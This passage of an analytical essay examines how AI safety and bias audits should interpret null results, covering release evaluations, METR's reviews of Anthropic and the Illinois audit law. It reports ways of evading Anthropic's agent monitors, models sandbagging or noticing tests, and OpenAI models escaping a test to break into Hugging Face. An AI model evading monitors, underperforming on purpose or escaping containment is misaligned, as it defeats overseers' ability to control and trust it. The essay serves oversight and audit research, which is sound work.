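The 3/n rule applies to real use only if the tests are a fair sample of it. Nazeri and colleagues gave the same model the same prompt at two settings of its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. They got no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a tester who used only the lower setting would have found none. The format of a test may matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that assessments that rely on multiple-choice questions will mischaracterise the risks from models' knowledge of weapons and hacking.

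Testers can also miss harmful answers by asking each question only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small safety-trained models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so testing with one answer per request missed a difference between the two models.

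Researchers have found ways to learn more from a small number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question, even when the model nearly always refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could estimate the risk for a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such a forecast is much more useful than a count of zero harmful answers, but it assumes that real users ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

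Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour, such as extremely long answers. They steered their tests towards prompts that produced progressively worse behaviour, then corrected their estimate for this. But they generated the prompts artificially and caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

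### How far a null result should change a belief

Unlike the zero-failure bound, Bayes' rule accounts for what an auditor had reason to believe before the test. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems like this one have a certain harm, and that the test finds it in half of those 20 and never gives a false alarm. The test then catches ten harmful systems and gives a null result for the other 90. Ten of those 90 are harmful, so a null result lowers the chance of harm from 20% to about 11%.

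If the test detects 90% of harms, it catches 18 of the 20 and gives a null result for 82 systems, two of which are harmful. The chance of harm then falls to about 2.4%. In general, if h is the chance of harm before the test and d is the share of harms that the test detects:

chance of harm after a null result = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

A null result is some evidence of absence whenever the test had some chance of finding the harm, and can be strong evidence if that chance was high. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes as a mantra among statisticians, is therefore too strong if taken literally. But audit reports rarely state the detection rate, and without it a reader cannot tell whether the figure is 11% or 2.4%.

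Repeating a test helps only if the second test could find harms the first missed. If the second test also detects half of harms, independently of the first, two null results lower the chance of harm to about 6%. If it uses the same questions and misses the same harms, the chance stays at 11%.

### The same problem in a bias audit

Suppose a hiring tool passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants in the long run. The true impact ratio is 0.70, well below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor has records for 350 white and 50 Black applicants, just enough to count as a robust sample under HireVue's testing rule, as ORCAA describes it.

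The auditor runs a standard test for a difference between two proportions at the 5% level, which here requires an observed gap of about 14.8 percentage points for significance. The true gap is 15 points, but by chance the observed gap will fall below 14.8 about half the time. The test therefore detects this large gap in only about half of such samples. In about a quarter of such samples, the observed impact ratio would be above 0.8.

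The test can miss the gap mainly because one group is so small. If the 400 applicants were instead 200 white and 200 Black, the test would find the gap about 86% of the time. Auditors cannot choose how many people of each race apply, but they can calculate in advance how often their test would find a gap large enough to matter, and publish that figure with the result. Missing data on applicants' race, which was common in New York's published audits, adds uncertainty that this calculation leaves out.

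### Why better elicitation can raise a score

Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness, which adding more questions would not fix on its own. Solving a task shows that the model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability. Evaluators call the effort to do so "elicitation", which includes giving the model suitable software tools, more computing time and more attempts.

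*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Newer models can also look much weaker than they are if testers limit them to too few tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for the best models rose from about two hours to about 14 when testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million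 tokens. In a simulated network attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

More computing raises scores on some tests far more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger computing budgets than testers usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit than one that was still rising when the testers stopped, but it shows only that a larger budget spent the same way no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or a different way of spending the budget might still raise a flat score, and new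 scaffolding greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's result.

How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting it to do dangerous work. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, provided nobody steals the model, because evaluators can use versions without safety training. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit, or might deliberately do badly in the test.

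They conclude that evaluations cannot set upper limits on capability. This is right if setting an upper limit requires proof. But testers who try many approaches with generous budgets and see no improvement have learned more than testers who try one approach once, and a decision about releasing a model rarely requires proof.

### Findings of harm can be wrong too

Companies can reply that findings of harm can also be wrong. In the nerve agent example, a chemist confirmed the instructions, but often nobody does a comparable check. Suppose again that 20 of 100 systems are harmful, and that the test detects half of the harmful systems but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags ten harmful systems and four harmless ones, so a finding of harm raises the chance that a system is harmful from 20% to about 71%. That justifies further investigation but not certainty.

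False alarms also accumulate as testers collect more answers. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge that scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful, and a different cut-off would have given different figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 harmless answers would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms probably do not explain most of the 74% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. It would have had to make many more mistakes with Llama's answers.

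Claims of bias are easier to dispute because this kind of bias is a difference between rates. One applicant's rejection cannot prove it, so the auditor needs a large sample to show either that bias exists or that it does not. The finding can also depend on the measure used. In Amsterdam, the welfare model appeared to be harder on non-Dutch applicants by three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by a fourth.

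A finding of harm is most clearly stronger evidence than a null result when the harm is an event other people can check, such as code breaking into a computer. The advantage is much smaller when the harm is a statistic.

### How to support a claim of absence

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that groups do not differ. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to a legal presumption that the system complies. The auditor can find enough evidence to reject that presumption, but cannot get statistically significant evidence that it is true. They point out that auditors could instead presume that a system is non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise.

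In an equivalence test, the auditor decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large. In the usual method, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside the chosen margin. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains this method for biologists.

Suppose an auditor decides that a gap of ten percentage points in either direction would matter, and finds pass rates of 50% for white applicants and 48% for Black applicants. With 350 white and 50 Black applicants, the confidence interval for the gap runs from 10 points in favour of Black applicants to 14 points in favour of white applicants. The tool fails the equivalence test because the sample is too small to rule out a serious gap, even though the observed gap is only 2 points. With ten times as many people in each group, the interval runs from about 2 points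 in favour of Black applicants to 6 points in favour of white applicants, and the tool passes.

Requiring an equivalence test can greatly change which null results count as evidence of no effect. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 null results that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. The project had counted 11 as successful replications because neither the original result nor the replication was significant. Only four of the 15 passed an equivalence test in both studies, even with a generous margin, and the remaining 11 were inconclusive. Pawel and colleagues note that researchers can almost always get a non-significant result by making the sample small enough. A company that wants a clean bias audit could do the same. An equivalence test would remove that incentive, because a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

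Someone still has to choose the margin, which statistics cannot determine. A margin of ten percentage points may be reasonable when half of all applicants pass. But for a job where 12% of one group and 3% of another pass, the nine-point gap would fall within that margin even though the impact ratio is 0.25.

Auditors can also measure their detection rate by planting harms and seeing how many they find. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models in which researchers deliberately planted hidden behaviours. The share of these behaviours that auditors find gives them a value for d in the formula above. That share varied greatly with how the models had been trained, and was lower for models trained more thoroughly not to confess. A detection rate from planted behaviours may therefore be too optimistic about behaviours that arise by themselves, but it is much better than none.

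Developers of frontier models increasingly combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart object that these arguments often rest on two weak premises. One is that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see milder versions of a dangerous capability before the dangerous one appears. The criticism is fair, but developers who write a safety case at least state their premises where critics can attack them, and they need not rely on a null result alone. If tests leave an 11% chance that a model could help with an attack, and there is a 10% chance that its safeguards would fail, the chance of both is about 1%. This assumes the two are independent, which is doubtful if the same team tested both and overlooked the same trick.

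### Logic and incentives

None of this depends on who runs the test. A university team and a hired contractor who each run the same 1,000 clean tests get the same upper limit, and a working exploit is just as dangerous if a competitor found it.

Incentives are a separate problem. A contractor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to run few tests, or to stop trying once the model has refused a few times. The company has a reason to hold back data. As Cen and Alur point out, if auditors presume that a system complies, a company gains nothing by giving them evidence that might overturn the presumption. Critics who build their reputations on exposing harm are tempted instead to try many measures and publish the worst result. If a critic compares the results of an unbiased tool in 20 independent ways at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will look significant.

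The remedies are different too. Rules such as the Gujarat experiment's random assignment and back-checks would make it easier to believe a contractor who reports 1,000 clean tests, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.299%. Ten thousand clean tests would lower that limit only if the contractor reported the results honestly.

An outsider who distrusts a critic's report of harm can often check it by repeating the one case reported. A contractor's finding of no harm is harder to check, because the outsider has to find out how many tests the contractor ran, what they covered and how hard the contractor tried to find harm, and the contract may keep all of that confidential.

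## Safety evaluations before frontier model releases

Before releasing a frontier model, developers test it for the abilities that worry them most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and treat not finding them as one reason to release it. Developers also fill nearly every role that critics of audits want to separate. They choose which dangers to test for, set the thresholds, run most of the tests, write up the results and decide whether to release the model.

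### How a release evaluation works

The developer starts from a list of threat areas. Google's list is in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy first published in May 2024 and updated twice by September 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers four areas: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research, where AI might speed up its own development faster than safety work can follow. Google also takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

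For each area, the developer sets thresholds, or levels of ability that call for extra precautions. Google calls them Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it the same protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. A model can therefore cross a threshold and still go on sale, with stronger safeguards.

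Testers look for dangerous abilities with sets of questions, hacking exercises and trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Anthropic reported five tests of Opus 5's hacking ability, along with simulated network attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute ran.

If the model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to find out whether its safeguards work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one set of tests for whether the filters cover the right requests and another for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the filters. Jailbreaks are the harder problem because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tried 200 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

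The developer then reports the results in the system card. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, so most outsiders can criticise the evaluation only after the release decision it was supposed to inform.

The developer decides whether to release a model. At Google DeepMind, an internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the safety assessments, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Outside testers give advice but cannot veto a launch, though a government sometimes can. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later, after a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access. The government acted after the release and used its export powers, so this was not a case of an evaluator failing a model.

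### Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser filters, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply to use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as strong, "which allows us to make it available to all users". The case for general release therefore depended on the filters as well as on null results.

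The system card covers biological threats, automated AI research, hacking, safeguards and alignment, among other subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, discusses three of Anthropic's conclusions:

- The model had not reached CB-2.
- The risk from misalignment was "low".
- The model had not triggered the threshold for automated AI research.

Mowshowitz agreed with the first, tentatively accepted the second and rejected the third.

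The evidence on CB-2 included a trial in which people used the model for scientific work. Thirteen of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 working on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days (about 120 hours), compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Both findings rest on people's judgements of how long the work would have taken without the model, but they suggest that it helped a great deal.

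The quality of the work was more reassuring, because no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Despite this null result, the model might have scored higher with better tools. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools rather than the model's abilities. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher when researchers improved its scaffolding. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have triggered CB-2. Without that threshold, a reader can agree that 3 out of 10 is low but can't tell whether 5 would have changed anything. Crime laboratories created the same difficulty when they wanted "high" likelihood ratios without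 defining "high".

### The dispute over automated research

The decision on automated research was much closer. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the report's less confident private version, in which the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

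METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version during a separate inspection of the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Four days after METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic released a more capable model and judged that this model had not crossed the threshold.

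Mowshowitz objected to that judgement, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. With an estimate that uncertain, the gap between 1.9 and 2 means very little, so the finding depends on how the developer handles uncertainty. Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed until the evidence was clear, whereas a more cautious developer could treat it as crossed once that became plausible. Anthropic had some grounds for its choice, since METR also thought the risk was low, but an early warning is not much use if a company waits for certainty before acting on it.

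### What METR could see and publish

METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 itself and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. It based this finding mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly under tight limits, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

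These observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the release. They concern a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic trained the model further during those weeks, the results may understate the released model's abilities.

METR was not paid for the work, so it had no fee to lose, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to test the next model. It also has an agreement with the company, so it is not a third party by the definition used here. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The researchers who studied pymetrics's hiring records had better terms, because pymetrics could not edit their findings.

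METR's work on four Anthropic models in 2026 varied in depth:

| Model and date of summary | What METR did | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and a separate research task | The tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities |
| Mythos 5.1, September | METR reviewed 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran a few tests over ten business days | Most of the evidence came from Anthropic |
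| Opus 5.5, September | METR ran five tasks over ten business days | METR did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or to assess alignment |
| Mythos 5.2, November | METR tested the model and used some information from Anthropic | The observations were nearly seven weeks old at release |

The row for Mythos 5.1 is the most troubling. In the model's system card, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research as low and added that METR's external testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers would naturally take this as independent confirmation. But METR had relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including the company's own benchmark scores, so some agreement was to be expected. METR disclosed this in its summary. The risk of audit-washing comes from Anthropic's shorter statement, which leaves out where the evidence came from.

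cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, raises a further problem, which is that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them, so that null results are weaker evidence than they look.

### Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to businesses, developers and the public on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Its safety report is more than 90 pages long. Google classes weapons, hacking and manipulation as misuse, and automated research and misalignment as loss of control. In the chapter on weapons, Google also considers whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

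On automated research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It reported that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved. This is much less alarming than METR's estimate for Anthropic. Google may be using AI less effectively in its research. It may also be measuring something different, because AI could double the speed of some well-defined tasks without doubling the speed of the whole process. Readers can't use the two companies' reports to judge which is closer to danger unless both measure acceleration in the same way.

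The companies also used outsiders differently. Google's report has a section of about a page on independent testing for each of the three kinds of misuse, but none in its assessment of automated research, which METR examined at Anthropic. So Google relied mostly on its own judgement in the area where an outsider had disagreed with Anthropic.

Google's reporting has still improved, since the 2026 report at least gives critics something to examine. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a shorter equivalent of a system card. It also did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

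### How much time outsiders get

Ten business days is short, but not unusually so. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies, that its longest period of continuous pre-release access for an outside evaluator was between three and five weeks. The evaluators could use the model with its safety filters off, which helps them measure its full abilities. The developer limited how many queries they could send, but allowed them more than customers.

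Evaluators have complained about such conditions for some time. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolding, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety tests, compared with months for earlier models.

More time would help evaluators only if their tests were hard enough. METR examined an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, during a limited period in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the tasks the model completes half the time take skilled humans 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

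An interval that wide suggests METR was running out of difficult tasks. Making new ones is slow, because timing one skilled person on a 55-hour task uses almost seven of the ten working days. By June, METR was saying it would need to develop more hard tasks before tests alone could set an upper limit on Mythos 5. Evaluators have to build those tasks between releases, which takes money, staff and cooperation from developers.

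*Frontier AI Auditing*, the report that described the AEF-1 standards, proposes four levels of assurance for outside assessments. The lowest is an audit of a system within a fixed period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's ten-day tests seem closest to the lowest level. Such tests still have some value, but a company that writes "external testing" in a system card does not have to say which level it means.

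### Scores for the companies' frameworks

The frameworks behind these evaluations are also weak by the standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical fields. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

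Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The first omission helps explain the arguments over Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had not published the feasibility score that would trigger CB-2, so Mowshowitz had to ask for it.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so they are only indirect evidence of what companies do. A cautious company with a vague policy would score badly, and a reckless one could improve its score by rewriting its policy without changing its practices. Some criteria may also be hard to meet because nobody can yet calculate the technology's risks. Airline regulators can use decades of accident records, but no developer has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. Even without such data, a developer could say in advance which test results would stop a release.

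### Unwelcome results in companies' own reports

The strongest reply to the charge of audit-washing is that developers sometimes report results that make them look bad. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A company interested only in reassurance would have kept the earlier wording. But Anthropic still released the model, and "low" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

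Even evaluators with unusually good access cannot always publish their evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. This is more openness than an ordinary confidentiality agreement allows, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

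### Withheld and restricted releases

Developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not release the model publicly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave access to only a handful of organisations. The restriction probably cost Anthropic sales, so this evaluation was not only symbolic.

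The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with filters that passed requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the filters conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. Customers lost a little convenience, and Anthropic could sell a model it had recently considered too dangerous to offer widely. Whether this was sensible or rushed depends on how well the filters resisted determined attackers, which the share of sessions affected does not measure.

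In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had considered Fable's safeguards strong enough for the public. These judgements could both be right if the next models are more dangerous. Because the pause is costly, it is good evidence that safety concerns can delay a release, though Anthropic chose to impose it and can choose to end it.

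Some employees doubt that filters will be enough. Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company can use a model in its own research for months before deciding whether to release it, so an evaluation timed for that decision would come too late to prevent harm during those months.

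## Inspections inside AI companies and laws requiring safety audits

Whether a company uses its own unreleased models safely depends partly on what it lets them do and how closely it watches them. Outsiders who only send questions to a model cannot see either. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR conducted the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. Illinois has since passed a law requiring yearly audits of the largest developers starting in 2028.

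### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as programming with little supervision. According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the company gave Rein substantial access to internal systems, and its staff answered questions. METR does not mention payment.

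The monitors are AI models that read records of what agents have done and flag anything suspicious. Rein found several ways around them. An agent could change one setting and become much less likely to be monitored. A bug, which Anthropic fixed within a day, left some agents' work unmonitored. Very basic tricks also reliably got past the monitors. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but by no means all.

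Anthropic's agents seemed not skilled enough to exploit most of these flaws. Rein showed models 32 ideas for getting around the company's controls, half of them good, and asked which were good. The best model judged 19 of the 32 correctly (59%), and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A human researcher got about 90% right on a sample of 12. But Rein's confidence in the monitoring depended substantially on the agents not knowing how it worked. If later models learned how it worked, for example by training on the company's code, the same flaws would become much more dangerous.

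METR at first published only a short summary. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. In May 2026, METR published detailed findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside several companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

Rein attacked a running system, which is a much better method than ORCAA's reliance on interviews and documents at HireVue. But only one person examined some of the systems, once, with the company's agreement, and METR described no procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a flaw.

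### METR's review of the sabotage report

In February, METR had begun a different kind of inspection, a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found some of the reasoning weak.

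Anthropic's main evidence that its model could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about risk, but it did not exist when the company was deciding whether to release the model.

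Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. The review therefore improved the report, but this doesn't show whether it improved the model.

The publication terms were worse than those of the pymetrics audit. Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. METR ended up rewording one minor point to reveal less. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it never appeared.

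A document review can expose a weak argument, such as one based on a survey whose respondents changed their minds, but it is much less likely to expose a bug that the company does not know about. METR seems to have recognised this, because its review recommended that someone attack the monitoring, as Rein did.

### What outside tests miss

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, much as a customer would, and so miss risks inside the company. Suppose two companies use the same model, but one confines it to a sealed test environment and the other lets it edit the code that trains its successor. An evaluator who queries the model over the internet will get the same score for both.

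If a company built a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date. Tests before public release also do not cover models that a company keeps for itself. Even when a model is released, tests of the finished version may miss behaviour that was visible partway through training.

Charnock and colleagues cite Rein's work as evidence but overstate one detail. They write that METR called the flaw in the monitoring settings "highly non-obvious" to someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR used that phrase about many of the flaws Rein found, without singling out this one, and described many others as easy to guess. The argument still holds, because someone has to test a guess on the real system to find out whether it works.

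An incident in July 2026 supports them better. OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its agents' activity. That figure could be accurate and still leave out the activity that mattered most, because the relevant monitors did not run on the tests involved.

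METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. The work took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work and its terms. The investigators still had far better access than a customer would, but only after the harm had occurred.

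### Permanent inspectors

To close the gaps between visits, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay in the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and evaluators could take serious concerns to its board. Some US industries already have permanent inspectors. A federal inspector must be present while a slaughterhouse operates, and regulators station at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant.

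Those inspectors work for the government, but a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can choose them and ask them to leave. Evaluators who work alongside the staff for a long time may also become more sympathetic to the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. They concede that rotation requires enough qualified people, and there are few.

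Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting such a team, with desks, company laptops and the same access as its own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI later made a similar commitment. Under Amodei's terms, Anthropic also could not redact a finding because it was unfavourable. This would address the objection to Anthropic's earlier veto, but the company could still redact commercially sensitive information, as it did with much of METR's evidence in October.

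A weaker arrangement would let the company block publication of the findings and disclose only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security, which is the original complaint about audit-washing.

### Four levels of assurance

The four levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would help readers of a system card distinguish a quick test from a long inspection.

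| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or basic failures in safeguards |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Whether the company tested the model as it said and followed its own rules for release |
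| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, and any decision they want to examine | Whether there are subtler problems across the company, with some protection against deliberate deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The company's full systems, hardware and governance, through tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Whether significant deception by the company can be ruled out |

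At level 1, auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they could not rule out abilities that better elicitation would reveal. At level 2, they could repeat some of the company's tests and catch it reporting only the favourable results.

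In January 2026 the report's contributors considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Several contributors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate models, so they would benefit from demand for deeper audits.

The levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. A level 2 audit could conclude, with moderate confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. The company could still advertise the level as if it were a safety rating.

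Real inspections also don't fit neatly into one level. Rein's exercise was as short as a level 1 audit but had deeper access in one area. Stating the level for each conclusion would be more useful than giving a company a single level.

### Who audits under the Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), usually called SB 315, on 6 July. Its audit requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A dangerous model trained with less computing would not meet the act's definition of a frontier model.

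From January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behavior.

The developer selects and pays the auditor. The statute calls the auditor a third party, but the audit is second-party by the definitions used here. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer. Random assignment and central payment removed that incentive in Gujarat. The law also doesn't limit how many years a developer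 can keep the same auditor, whereas Europe's Digital Services Act does.

Illinois requires auditors of AI developers to have relevant expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that no licence, registry or disciplinary board exists for such auditors. They also claim that the law forbids the research relationships many specialist evaluators have with developers. This seems too strong, since the statute bars financial interests and does not mention research. Both Malackowskis help run an AI assurance company, which could profit from this new market.

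### What Illinois auditors check

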